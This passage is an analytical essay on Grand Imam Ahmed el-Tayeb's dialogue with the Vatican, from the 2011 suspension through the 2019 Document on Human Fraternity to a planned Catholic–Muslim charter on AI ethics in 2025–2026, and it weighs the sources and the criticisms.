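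On 10 January Benedict returned to the subject in his annual address to diplomats, citing an "urgent need" for governments in the region to adopt "effective measures for the protection of religious minorities" (Catholic News Agency, 2011). Egypt recalled its ambassador the next day. On 20 January the Islamic Research Academy, chaired by el-Tayeb, voted unanimously to suspend the dialogue indefinitely. Al-Azhar blamed Benedict's "repeated attacks on Islam", according to Dawn's *Egypt's Sunni body freezes dialogue with Vatican* (2011). The word "repeated" suggests that the scholars had not forgotten his 2006 lecture. *Al-Azhar suspends dialogue with Vatican, Holy See wants to maintain ties* (Fathi, 2011) quotes an adviser to el-Tayeb who called the pope's talk of persecution in Muslim countries "far from the truth".

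Shah argued at the time in *A Muslim-Catholic Cold War?* that Al-Azhar was following the Egyptian state, because the suspension came soon after the ambassador's recall. That is plausible for the formal break, but el-Tayeb had objected nine days before the recall, so he was not simply taking instructions. His comparison with Iraq was weak, since Benedict's predecessor, John Paul II, had publicly opposed the 2003 invasion. His objection to interference was stronger, because European powers had long used the protection of Eastern Christians as a reason to intervene in the region.

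His own answer to the violence was an Egyptian institution, the House of the Egyptian Family. Hassan (2020), in *Al-Azhar Initiative of Bayt al-ʿĀʾila (the House of the Egyptian Family)*, writes that el-Tayeb decided on it after an attack on a Baghdad church in October 2010 and took it up again after the Alexandria bombing. He planned it with Shenouda III, the Coptic Orthodox pope. The cabinet set it up later in 2011. Casper (2015), in *The Egyptian Family House*, writes that by 2015 it had a 27-member council led jointly by the Grand Imam and the Coptic pope, eight committees and nine regional branches. One committee brought groups of seventy Muslim and Christian clergy together for three-day retreats, four times a year.

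The results were modest. In Port Said a priest and a sheikh stopped a family quarrel from becoming a sectarian clash. In Alexandria, where the bombing had taken place, the branch had about a hundred members and a building from the governor, but had organised little. Its leaders encouraged members to travel to meetings with a colleague of the other faith, but only about half did.

### A council in Abu Dhabi

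The dialogue with Rome stayed frozen for five years, during which el-Tayeb acquired a second institution that later organised much of his work with Francis. On 19 July 2014 he and Abdallah bin Bayyah, a Mauritanian jurist, announced the Muslim Council of Elders at a press conference in Abu Dhabi, in the United Arab Emirates. Bin Bayyah's Forum for Promoting Peace in Muslim Societies had recommended such a body in March, at a meeting of more than 250 scholars and thinkers.

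The Council began with fourteen members. Gulf News' *Muslim Council of Elders set up in Abu Dhabi* names several of them, including the Grand Mufti of Dubai, Ahmad al-Haddad, and the American scholar Abdul Hakim Jackson, who read out the founding statement. The founders promised to reunite the Muslim world, oppose extremist ideas and help end sectarian violence. Kaltham al-Muhairi, the only woman among them, said that they had not yet decided how often to meet or whom to advise, according to The National's *Muslim Council*.

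As chairman, el-Tayeb presides over the Council's meetings and speaks for it in public. The Council also lets him organise conferences abroad without using Al-Azhar's Egyptian budget. A secretary-general presumably handles the administration. The current secretary-general, Judge Mohamed Abdelsalam, was el-Tayeb's adviser for eight years, according to the Muslim Council of Elders' *About Us*.

The Council calls itself autonomous. In its founding statement, which Zawya (2014) carried from the Emirati state news agency, the members also pledged not to become a party to any political, religious or ethnic conflict. But at the launch el-Tayeb thanked the leaders of the Emirates for taking the initiative, and bin Bayyah said those leaders had convened the meeting where the scholars agreed on the plan.

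Scholars of the Gulf generally see the Council as part of Emirati foreign policy. The Emirates regarded the Muslim Brotherhood as a threat, while Qatar supported it and hosted the International Union for Muslim Scholars, headed by the Brotherhood's best-known preacher, Yusuf al-Qaradawi. The Oasis Center's *Behind the Gulf crisis lies a religious rift within the Sunni world* explains that the Emirates had no traditional seat of Islamic learning, so they paid for new, "nominally independent" bodies and put eminent foreign scholars in charge.

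The clearest test came in June 2017, when the Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Bahrain and Egypt cut ties with Qatar. In this dispute, the Council and al-Qaradawi's union each sided with their host country. Kristin Smith Diwan recounts in *Qatar Crisis Stirs Islamic Debates*, published by AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf, that the Council tweeted its support for the measures and condemned Qatar for allegedly funding terrorists, while the union declared the boycott forbidden under Islamic law. Al-Azhar also praised the measures. The Council's tweets are hard to reconcile with its founders' promise to stay out of political conflicts.

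But el-Tayeb had his own reasons to join. He had opposed the Brotherhood since his years as university president, and in 2014 he was coming under pressure from Sisi, so a foreign platform was useful to him. His hosts did not back him on every question. Abu Dhabi television regularly featured Muhammad Shahrur, a Syrian who reinterpreted the Quran in ways that traditional scholars rejected and who disagreed with el-Tayeb in a debate over women's inheritance.

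### Who counts as a Sunni

In August 2016 el-Tayeb gave the opening speech at a conference of more than 200 scholars in Grozny, the capital of the Russian republic of Chechnya. A fund named after the father of Ramzan Kadyrov, Chechnya's ruler, convened the conference with the Tabah Foundation of Abu Dhabi. The scholars met to discuss the proper meaning of *Ahl al-Sunna*, "the people of the Sunna", because jihadists were claiming the name for themselves.

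The participants' closing statement, *Who are the Ahl al-Sunna?* (2016), defines Sunnis by Ash'ari or Maturidi theology, the four schools of law and the Sufism of al-Junayd. The English version also includes some of the *Ahl al-Hadith*, scholars who rely on the Prophet's recorded sayings and distrust speculative theology. Those included practise *tafwid*, which means leaving it to God to know what the Quran means by, say, God's hand.

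Salafis also claim descent from the Ahl al-Hadith, but the exception did not cover most of them because they reject *tafwid*. They hold that the words have their ordinary meaning and that only the manner is unknown. The signatories also named "Salafi-takfirists" alongside Islamic State as modern successors of the Kharijites, an early sect known for declaring other Muslims unbelievers. The statement left the theology of the Saudi religious establishment outside Sunni Islam, though it did not call ordinary Salafis unbelievers.

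Saudi Arabia's Council of Senior Scholars objected, and al-Qaradawi condemned the choice of a Russian host while Russian aircraft were bombing Sunni rebels in Syria. AGSI's *Who Is Sunni?*, also by Diwan, notes the irony of Saudi clerics appealing for inclusiveness when their own school had rarely practised it.

El-Tayeb's part in the definition is disputed. ICT, an Israeli counter-terrorism institute, writes that he announced it himself at the end of the conference, and Al Majalla also credits him with it. But Arnaut and Tuayev (2016), in *Arab scholars Ali al-Jifri and Ahmed el-Tayeb renounce Grozny fatwa*, quote him as saying that he left after the opening and that nobody consulted him about the text. Al-Azhar added that in his speech he had counted the Ahl al-Hadith as Sunnis, without the restriction about *tafwid*. According to Asharq Al-Awsat, he also insisted that he had excluded no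 Islamic sect.

His account is more convincing on authorship. The organisers credited him only with the opening speech, although they used his authority by calling that speech the conference's "foundational document". His account also fits his earlier teaching. As university president he had defended the Mu'tazilites, a rationalist school that many Sunnis consider heretical, and told students that disagreement should not exclude anyone from being a Muslim, according to Naharnet.

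Even so, he could have foreseen trouble at a conference on who is a Sunni that hardly any Salafis attended. Al-Azhar also had practical reasons to retreat. Al-Monitor (2016) noted that Riyadh was an important supporter of Sisi, and The Times of Israel's *Sunni Islam riven anew by ancient dispute* reported that Saudi money was paying for renovations at Al-Azhar. A senior Al-Azhar delegation later travelled to Saudi Arabia to say that Al-Azhar had nothing to do with the statement.

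### Five meetings with Francis

Benedict resigned in February 2013, and his successor, Francis, made better relations with Muslims a priority. He and el-Tayeb met five times between May 2016 and February 2019.

Francis and el-Tayeb first met at the Vatican on 23 May 2016, for about half an hour. No Grand Imam had visited a pope there before. Francis said that "the meeting is the message". The two men signed nothing, but the meeting ended the rupture, and in February 2017 Vatican and Al-Azhar officials held a seminar in Cairo on violence in the name of religion.

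Francis went to Cairo on 28 April 2017 for a peace conference organised by Al-Azhar and the Muslim Council of Elders. Less than three weeks earlier, Islamic State suicide bombers had killed more than forty people at two Coptic churches on Palm Sunday. Francis called for a clear rejection of all violence in God's name. El-Tayeb agreed, but argued that nobody should judge Islam or any other religion by the crimes of some followers. They again issued no joint text. Still, much had changed since 2011, because a pope was now speaking about attacks on Egyptian Christians as Al-Azhar's guest.

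They met again at the Vatican on 7 November 2017, when el-Tayeb was in Rome for one of the Council's conferences on relations between East and West. This visit produced no public agreement either, though it may have led to the later document. El-Tayeb said in Abu Dhabi that a young guest had proposed the idea over a meal at Francis's residence. The meal seems most likely to have taken place during the November 2017 visit, because the drafting reportedly took about a year. They met privately again in October 2018.

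In February 2019 Francis became the first pope to visit the Arabian Peninsula. He met the Muslim Council of Elders at Abu Dhabi's Grand Mosque on 4 February, and that evening he and el-Tayeb signed the Document on Human Fraternity. According to the council, the Emirati vice-president, Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, gave both men a joint award for human fraternity during the visit.

### The Document on Human Fraternity

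Small teams drafted the text in confidence. Abdelsalam worked on it for el-Tayeb, and Francis's secretary, Yoannis Lahzi Gaid, an Egyptian Coptic Catholic priest, did so for the pope. Francis told reporters on the flight home that several theologians had also read it for him, including the official theologian of the papal household.

Both traditions are easy to recognise in *A Document on Human Fraternity for World Peace and Living Together* (2019), which the Council has published in Arabic and English. It opens with invocations in the name of God, the poor, orphans, refugees and others, one of which repeats the Quranic teaching that whoever kills one person has, as it were, killed all humanity. Its warning of a "third world war being fought piecemeal" uses a favourite phrase of Francis's.

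The signatories declare that religions have never caused war or hatred, and they blame such evils on departures from religious teaching, on politicians who exploit religion and on some clerics' interpretations. This is hard to defend as history and makes more sense as a claim about what religion ought to be. The admission about clerics is useful because it allows that religious scholars share some responsibility. The signatories then ask everyone to stop using God's name to justify killing, displacement, terrorism and oppression, adding that God needs no one to defend him.

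The Document on Human Fraternity attributes terrorism to misreadings of scripture combined with hunger, poverty and injustice. It calls on states to treat money, weapons and media cover for terrorists as international crimes. This demand resembles the Emirati case against Qatar, which was then still under embargo, but the document names no country. Nor does it mention the war the Emirates were fighting in Yemen. Francis had called for a truce there on the day he left for Abu Dhabi.

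Under the Document on Human Fraternity, everyone has a right to freedom of belief, thought, expression and practice. The Arabic text calls for the "criminalisation" of forcing people into a religion, while the English says only that such force "must be rejected". Neither version mentions a right to leave a religion.

The citizenship clause comes closest to settling the quarrel of 2011, when Benedict asked governments to protect "religious minorities" and el-Tayeb took this as foreign interference in Egyptian affairs. The signatories call for full citizenship with equal rights and duties, and for an end to the use of the word "minorities" in a way that excludes people. They argue that the term makes people feel isolated and inferior and makes discrimination more likely. Al-Azhar had taken the same position in a declaration on citizenship in March 2017. Equal citizenship gives Christians a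 stronger claim than protection does, and they can make it as Egyptians. However, the clause does not say how to deal with existing inequalities, and a community may find it harder to complain of discrimination if it cannot call itself a minority.

El-Tayeb and Francis call women's rights to education, work and political activity an urgent necessity. They condemn sexual exploitation and ask for changes to laws that deny women their full rights. But they oppose only social pressures that conflict with the principles of a woman's "faith and dignity", and they say nothing about equality in divorce or inheritance. El-Tayeb could therefore sign without changing the views on family law he had defended as mufti. Francis, whose Church ordains only men, had no reason to press for broader wording.

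The Document on Human Fraternity states that God creates all people equal in rights, duties and dignity, and that life is a gift nobody may take away or threaten. On this basis it condemns genocide, terrorism, forced displacement, organ trafficking, abortion and euthanasia, which the Arabic text calls "(un)merciful death". The clause on abortion follows Catholic teaching closely, whereas some classical Muslim jurists allowed abortion early in pregnancy. The list omits the death penalty, although Francis had revised the Catholic catechism six months earlier to call it inadmissible. El-Tayeb accepted the death penalty, so the two men presumably could not agree on it.

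The Document has moral authority but no legal force, since it is not a treaty and no body enforces it. The signatories promise to bring it to political and religious leaders and ask for its principles to be included in laws, school curricula and the media. They speak in the name of Catholics and Muslims "of the East and West". Francis could commit the Catholic Church to a policy of dialogue, but Sunni Islam has no comparable hierarchy, so el-Tayeb could direct only Al-Azhar and had to persuade everyone else.

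### Does God will many religions?

The most serious Catholic objection was to the signatories' statement that the diversity of religions, colour, sex, race and language is "willed by God in His wisdom". Critics pointed out that the Church regards Christianity as the one true religion. If God positively wills other religions as he wills the difference between men and women, missionary work seems to lose its purpose.

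Athanasius Schneider, an auxiliary bishop in Kazakhstan, raised this with Francis in person on 1 March 2019. By Schneider's account, the pope told him he could explain the phrase as referring to God's "permissive will", a traditional term for what God allows without directly wanting it. Schneider asked for an official correction and did not get one, but Francis used the same explanation at a public audience on 3 April.

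His answer is orthodox but fits the sentence badly. The sentence lists religion alongside sex and race, and Catholics do not say that God merely permits differences of sex or race. The Arabic makes this worse, because it adds that God created human beings with this diversity and made it a fixed principle from which freedom of belief follows.

The wording was much less troublesome for el-Tayeb. The Quran says that God could have made humanity a single community and did not. Ash'aris also believe that God creates every event, so he wills even unbelief, though he does not approve of it. An Ash'ari can therefore accept the sentence and still consider Islam the only true religion. Each man could probably sign it in good conscience because his tradition distinguishes what God wills, or allows, from what God approves.

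### Criticism of el-Tayeb's record

Other critics doubted that el-Tayeb was suited to write such a text. According to the Israeli news site Ynet, he told a rally at Al-Azhar mosque in November 2011 that Jews throughout the world were trying to prevent Egyptian and Islamic unity. He also said that Jews were attacking the al-Aqsa mosque in Jerusalem, and that Muslims would not let Zionists "Judaise" the city. The claim about Jews throughout the world is a conspiracy theory about a people, whereas the remarks about Jerusalem concern a political conflict and are ones many Egyptian politicians would have made.

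He made a similar remark in an October 2013 television interview, which the monitoring group MEMRI translated, quoting a Quranic verse on the hostility of Jews towards Muslims and applying it to the present. No public retraction of either statement has come to light. His newspaper articles of 2007 had been more generous to Judaism. The Document's clause on places of worship is somewhat uneven in the same way. The English version asks for the protection of "synagogues, churches and mosques", while the Arabic uses a general word for temples instead of "synagogues".

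His views on apostasy bear more directly on what he signed. In March 2016 he told members of the German parliament that the Quran guarantees freedom of belief. That June, a few weeks after his first visit to Francis, he said on Egyptian television that the four Sunni schools of law agree that an apostate must repent or be killed. He acknowledged that the Quran sets no punishment for apostasy in this life and that the jurists rely on sayings of the Prophet. He justified treating apostasy as a crime by comparing it to high treason, since he said it now often takes the form of an attack on society.

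El-Tayeb's reluctance to practise takfir gives some protection to Muslims whom others accuse of unbelief, but it does not help a person who openly leaves Islam. The comparison with treason could lead to a milder rule, since someone who quietly changes religion betrays no one, and some modern Muslim jurists have reached that conclusion. El-Tayeb did not do so in 2016, and the guarantee of free belief he signed three years later left the question open.

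## After the document: two popes and a charter on AI, 2019–2026

El-Tayeb and Francis had promised to take the Document on Human Fraternity to governments, schools and the media. In August 2019 a new body based in Abu Dhabi, the Higher Committee of Human Fraternity, took on this work. Its seven original members were the president of Al-Azhar University, the head of the Vatican's office for dialogue with other religions, three Emiratis, and Abdelsalam and Gaid, who had drafted the text. A rabbi from Washington joined soon afterwards. Abdelsalam became secretary-general, according to the Berkley Center's *Mohamed Abdelsalam*.

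El-Tayeb met Francis at the Vatican again on 15 November 2019. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Pope Francis, Al-Azhar’s Grand Imam Confirm Continued Cooperation to Achieve ‘Human Fraternity’* reports that both men thanked Abu Dhabi's crown prince, Mohammed bin Zayed, for supporting the document and the committee. They also discussed children's safety online, and el-Tayeb pressed for faster action. Their early interest in digital technology later led to their project on AI.

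### What the document produced

In October 2020 Francis published *Fratelli tutti*, an encyclical on fraternity and social friendship. Encyclicals are among the most authoritative forms of papal teaching, and it was very unusual for a pope to credit a Muslim leader in one. Francis wrote that el-Tayeb had particularly encouraged him, named him five times and reprinted part of their joint appeal for peace. He left out the sentence Bishop Schneider had objected to, which said that God willed the diversity of religions. El-Tayeb welcomed the encyclical as an extension of the document. The encyclical may prove to be the document's most durable result, because later popes build on encyclicals, whereas a joint declaration can easily lapse when a signatory dies.

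The committee's main diplomatic success was the International Day of Human Fraternity. In December 2019 its members asked the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, to support an international day on the anniversary of the signing, and a year later the General Assembly established it by consensus on 4 February. The resolution invites governments to observe the day but imposes no obligations. Al-Azhar held a ceremony at its headquarters for the 2026 anniversary, according to Egypt Independent's *Al Azhar celebrates International Day of Human Fraternity* (2026).

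The document's most visible result is the Abrahamic Family House, which opened in Abu Dhabi in early 2023. It consists of a mosque, a church and a synagogue, which the architect David Adjaye designed as three cubes of equal size. The mosque is named after el-Tayeb, the church after St Francis of Assisi, and the synagogue after Maimonides, the medieval Jewish philosopher.

El-Tayeb was wary of how people might interpret the word "Abrahamic", which had also gained a political meaning in 2020, when the Emirates and Israel established relations under the Abraham Accords. In November 2021, at an event for the tenth anniversary of the House of the Egyptian Family, he attacked the idea of merging Judaism, Christianity and Islam into a single "Abrahamic religion". He argued that God had made people different in belief, so uniting them in one faith was impossible and trying would threaten their freedom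 of belief. His premise is the same as that of the disputed sentence in the Document on Human Fraternity, and it shows that he never meant cooperation to blur the differences between religions.

There is much less evidence that the document has reduced violence or widened religious freedom. In an interview for the National Catholic Register's *Will There Be a Joint Catholic–Muslim Document on AI?*, Abdelsalam lists its achievements as the UN day, the Abrahamic Family House, courses at universities such as Georgetown, and the Zayed Award for Human Fraternity, an annual prize worth a million dollars. He also says that several countries, including the Emirates, Egypt, Bahrain, Italy and Lebanon, have adopted the text as a "national declaration". But he does not explain what this commits them to, and he gives no example of a government that treats its citizens differently as a result. The prize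 mostly rewards people for work they were already doing, so the document did not cause that work.

In a more concrete case, Timor-Leste's parliament adopted the document in 2022, and Francis praised the plan to teach it in schools when he visited in 2024. But almost all Timorese are Catholic, and the country has little religious conflict for the lessons to reduce.

Egypt would be a better test. Its government has legalised more than 3,000 unlicensed churches and church buildings, a real gain for Christians, but it did so under a law passed in 2016, three years before the document. Officials still generally refuse to register a Muslim's conversion to Christianity, the kind of case that el-Tayeb and Francis avoided in 2019. Nobody seems to have seriously tried to measure the document's effects, for example by comparing schools that teach it with similar schools that do not. The institutions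 give Catholic and Muslim officials regular reasons to meet, but any larger benefit is unproven.

### Francis's last years

The two men continued to meet. In October 2021 they joined other religious leaders at the Vatican in an appeal on climate change, and in September 2022 they attended a congress of religious leaders in Kazakhstan.

Their meeting in Bahrain in November 2022 led to talks between Sunnis and Shiites. Francis met the Muslim Council of Elders there, and el-Tayeb, in a speech at a conference on dialogue between East and West, invited Shiite scholars to talks with Sunnis and asked both sides to give up hate speech and takfir. Al-Azhar and the Council helped to organise a first large conference between the two sides in Bahrain in February 2025. Hostility between Sunnis and Shiites had fed the wars in Iraq and Syria, so progress on this could save more lives than further agreement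 between el-Tayeb and the Vatican. But Bahrain was an awkward host, because its Sunni monarchy rules a large Shiite community that has long complained of discrimination.

Francis died on 21 April 2025. Gulf News' *Al Azhar Imam Ahmed Al Tayyeb mourns Pope Francis* quotes el-Tayeb's Facebook tribute, in which he called the pope "a true friend to Muslims, sincere in his pursuit of peace". El-Tayeb also recalled Francis's stand against Islamophobia and his last words in defence of the Palestinians. In his Easter message the day before he died, Francis had called for a ceasefire in Gaza.

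### Contacts with Leo XIV

The cardinals elected Leo XIV on 8 May 2025, and el-Tayeb telephoned him six days later. The Muslim Council of Elders' *In a phone call, the Grand Imam of Al-Azhar* (2025) reports that they agreed to continue on "the path of human fraternity" and jointly called for an end to the wars in Gaza, Ukraine and Sudan. Sudan was a delicate subject for the Council, which is based in the Emirates. UN experts had described as credible the reports that the Emirates were arming one side, although the Emirati government denies this.

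Leo also received Abdelsalam that month. The Muslim Council of Elders said Abdelsalam's delegation was the first Muslim delegation to meet the new pope. Soon after the election, the Council issued a joint charter on the rights of older persons with the Pontifical Academy for Life and AARP, the American association for older people. The Council called the charter's launch the Vatican's first official activity under Leo.

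El-Tayeb went to Rome that October for a peace meeting organised by the Community of Sant'Egidio, a Catholic lay movement, but apparently did not see the pope. A week later Archbishop Edgar Peña Parra, one of the most senior officials in the Vatican's Secretariat of State, visited him in Cairo and said that Leo was looking forward to meeting him. El-Tayeb recalled his telephone conversation with Leo and asked the archbishop to invite the pope to Al-Azhar, according to the Muslim Council of Elders (2025). The invitation does not seem to have led to a visit so far. In October 2026 el-Tayeb sent Leo a message wishing him a quick recovery after surgery in Rome to remove a growth, according to the Egyptian news site فيتو.

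Relations are therefore friendly but less personal than under Francis. El-Tayeb and Francis took almost three years after their first meeting in May 2016 to reach a joint text, so a slow start with Leo is not a bad sign in itself, though it does matter for the project Francis left unfinished.

### The charter on AI

Abdelsalam said in the National Catholic Register that a joint document on the ethics of artificial intelligence was nearly complete and its release planned when Francis died. The Register writes that Francis had been ready to sign it. Abdelsalam was well placed to know, but he had an interest in presenting the project as close to success. He also told the Russian Orthodox Church that he was working with Catholics on the moral questions AI raises.

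El-Tayeb announced the planned AI charter on 27 May 2025, in his opening speech at the Arab Media Summit in Dubai. According to the Muslim Council of Elders' *The Grand Imam unveils a forthcoming global document on AI ethics* (2025), he said that he and Francis had started it together and that talks with the Vatican's new leadership were continuing. He warned that AI could threaten humanity without clear ethical rules and professional safeguards. He asked experts and lawmakers to protect AI from misuse, guided by principles that reject "hegemony, exploitation, and cultural domination".

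Those words were close to the theme of the whole speech. El-Tayeb spent most of it on Gaza, Islamophobia and the Western media, which he accused of attacking the family and religious belief in Eastern societies. He also complained that digital platforms manipulate young people's emotions and separate them from their communities. He sees AI partly as a new form of an older problem, in which Arabs and Muslims depend on technology and ideas that other people control. In January 2020, he had similarly complained that Egypt could not make its own car parts.

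He described the project again in Rome on 26 October 2025, this time as a "Global Charter on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence". Ahram Online's *World silence on Gaza a 'betrayal of human conscience'* (2025) reports that he named Al-Azhar, the Vatican and the Muslim Council of Elders as the partners. He said the charter would ensure that technology serves people and does not control them. His audience included the president of Italy and the queen of the Belgians. He did not present a draft or give a date.

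#### Leo's own encyclical

Leo then set out a Catholic position on his own, in an encyclical on protecting the human person in the age of AI, which the Vatican announced in *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). He signed the encyclical on 15 May 2026, exactly 135 years after Leo XIII's *Rerum Novarum*, which dealt with workers' rights in the industrial age. According to the Associated Press report *Pope calls for robust regulation of AI in manifesto* (PBS NewsHour, 2026), Leo wants strong regulation and wants developers to work for the common good instead of profit.

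Saleh (2026), in *الرسالة العامة «الإنسانية الرائعة» للبابا ليون الرابع عشر ومجموعة عمل Pluriel*, sees the encyclical and el-Tayeb's planned charter as parts of the same call for a global ethics of AI. The two are compatible, and the encyclical could make agreement on the charter easier because the Vatican's negotiators now know what their pope thinks. But it could also make a joint text less urgent for the Vatican, which has already stated its position.

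The Vatican has other Muslim partners. In June 2026, a week after the encyclical appeared, the head of the Pontifical Academy for Life discussed cooperation on AI ethics with Abdallah bin Bayyah's Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace, according to Aletihad's *Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace, Vatican’s Pontifical Academy for Life discuss cooperation* (2026). El-Tayeb and bin Bayyah had announced the Muslim Council of Elders together in 2014.

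#### What el-Tayeb asks for

He gave his fullest statement on AI on 28 June 2026, when he received Amina Mohammed, the UN's deputy secretary-general, in Cairo. She had come to launch a UN initiative on AI and sustainable development at Al-Azhar. The Muslim Council of Elders (2026) reports that he accepted that scientific progress is essential, but raised several objections to the way AI is developing:

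- People who rely on it too much are already losing some of their critical thinking and creativity.
- Some use it to get around ethical standards and to take credit for other people's work.
- A small number of people could come to control it, and with it the fate of nations and the direction of their development.
- Without an ethical framework, human dignity and the principles of the revealed religions could decline.

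The third point is the strongest. Training the most capable models costs so much that few companies can do it, and most countries, including Egypt, have little influence over those companies. The first point is plausible, but el-Tayeb cited no research for it.

He said the world should worry less about how far AI will advance than about who will regulate it, on what values, and who will answer for the results. His own answers are still general. He wants clear ethical rules, professional safeguards and protection against domination by a few, and he sees Al-Azhar as the right institution to lead a global discussion of technology and values. In these speeches he did not say whether the rules should be laws or voluntary standards, whether developers should pay for harm their systems cause, or whether armies should be able to use AI to choose targets.

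One of his arguments may make the charter harder to draft. The Bahraini newspaper *Akhbar al-Khaleej* quotes him as telling Mohammed that "eternal human values" are really the religious values of the heavenly messages. Leo could probably accept something close to this, but many engineers and governments could not, although they might agree with every practical rule that followed. If the charter is to guide the people who build AI, it will need wording that a person without religion can sign.

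#### What is still missing

At a UN meeting on AI governance in Geneva on 6 July 2026, Abdelsalam called for a global framework based on justice, responsibility, transparency and the protection of human dignity (Muslim Council of Elders, 2026). He was speaking about AI governance in general, so it is only a reasonable guess that the charter will contain the same four principles. He said work on the charter was continuing with Al-Azhar and "international stakeholders". The Council's report of his remarks does not name the Vatican as a partner, which may not be significant, although el-Tayeb had named it in Rome the previous October.

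By early December 2026 there was still no sign of a published charter. In October a representative of the Muslim Council of Elders spoke about religion and AI at a conference at Brigham Young University in the United States. The Emirati newspaper *Al Bayan* reported that he called for religious leaders to help shape AI policy and praised the Document on Human Fraternity, but its report did not mention the charter.

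Nobody can judge how useful the charter would be without a text. It also has no signatories, and el-Tayeb has not explained who would check whether companies or governments followed it. The four principles would not add much by themselves, since UNESCO's member states endorsed very similar ones in 2021. The difficult part is deciding what to do when principles conflict. For example, a company that is fully transparent about how its model works may make the model easier to misuse.

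Francis's death explains some of the delay, but probably not all of it, because the Council and a Vatican body completed the joint charter on older persons during the change of popes. That charter was easier to complete, however, because its subject is less contentious and officials signed it instead of the pope and the Grand Imam.

The main risk is "ethics washing", in which talks between companies and religious leaders produce only symbolic promises and no action. Brian Patrick Green, an ethicist representing the Vatican, warned against it in July 2026 at a panel of religious and technology leaders that the Council held in Geneva (Muslim Council of Elders, 2026). El-Tayeb could reduce this risk by setting rules for how Al-Azhar's schools, university and scholars use AI, without waiting for a government or a company.

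#### Two other texts

Journalists could easily confuse the planned charter with the Rome Call for AI Ethics, which the Pontifical Academy for Life launched in 2020 with Microsoft and IBM among the first signatories. Muslim and Jewish representatives joined in January 2023. FAO's *AI Ethics* (2023) shows that the Muslim representative came from bin Bayyah's organisation, not Al-Azhar. More religions signed in Hiroshima in July 2024, and the Vatican's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024) reports eleven world religions and sixteen new signatories at that event. The Rome Call is voluntary, but it has a public text and technology companies have signed it.

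The Riyadh Charter on Artificial Intelligence for the Islamic World is a government project. A Saudi state agency and ICESCO, an intergovernmental body for education, science and culture in Muslim countries, launched it in September 2024. They report in *Riyadh Charter on Artificial Intelligence for the Islamic World* (2026) that 53 of ICESCO's member countries approved it in March 2025. They intend it to reflect Islamic values they find missing from other international charters. El-Tayeb's charter would differ from the Riyadh Charter and those other charters if he and the pope signed it together, as he and Pope Francis signed the 2019 document in Abu Dhabi.

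### His standing at eighty

El-Tayeb turned 80 in January 2026, and admirers marked the year with a book of tributes and articles such as Badrawi's. Books of this kind are meant to praise, and their contributors are usually friends, colleagues and allies. Few people would use a birthday to ask about the killings at Rabaa or the punishment for apostasy. The tributes are useful for personal memories and for showing who wants to be associated with him, but are poor evidence of his achievements.

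The behaviour of outside institutions is better evidence. The UN chose Al-Azhar to launch its AI initiative, and the Vatican sent a senior official to Cairo to maintain the relationship after Francis's death. Both had an interest in finding a Muslim partner whom governments and believers would recognise, but they could have chosen someone else.

In October 2026 *al-Dustur* quoted the head of the Qatar National Library, who also praised el-Tayeb as a model of the scholar who combines deep learning with wise leadership. The praise was unexpected because the Muslim Council of Elders, which el-Tayeb chaired, had publicly supported the boycott of Qatar in 2017.
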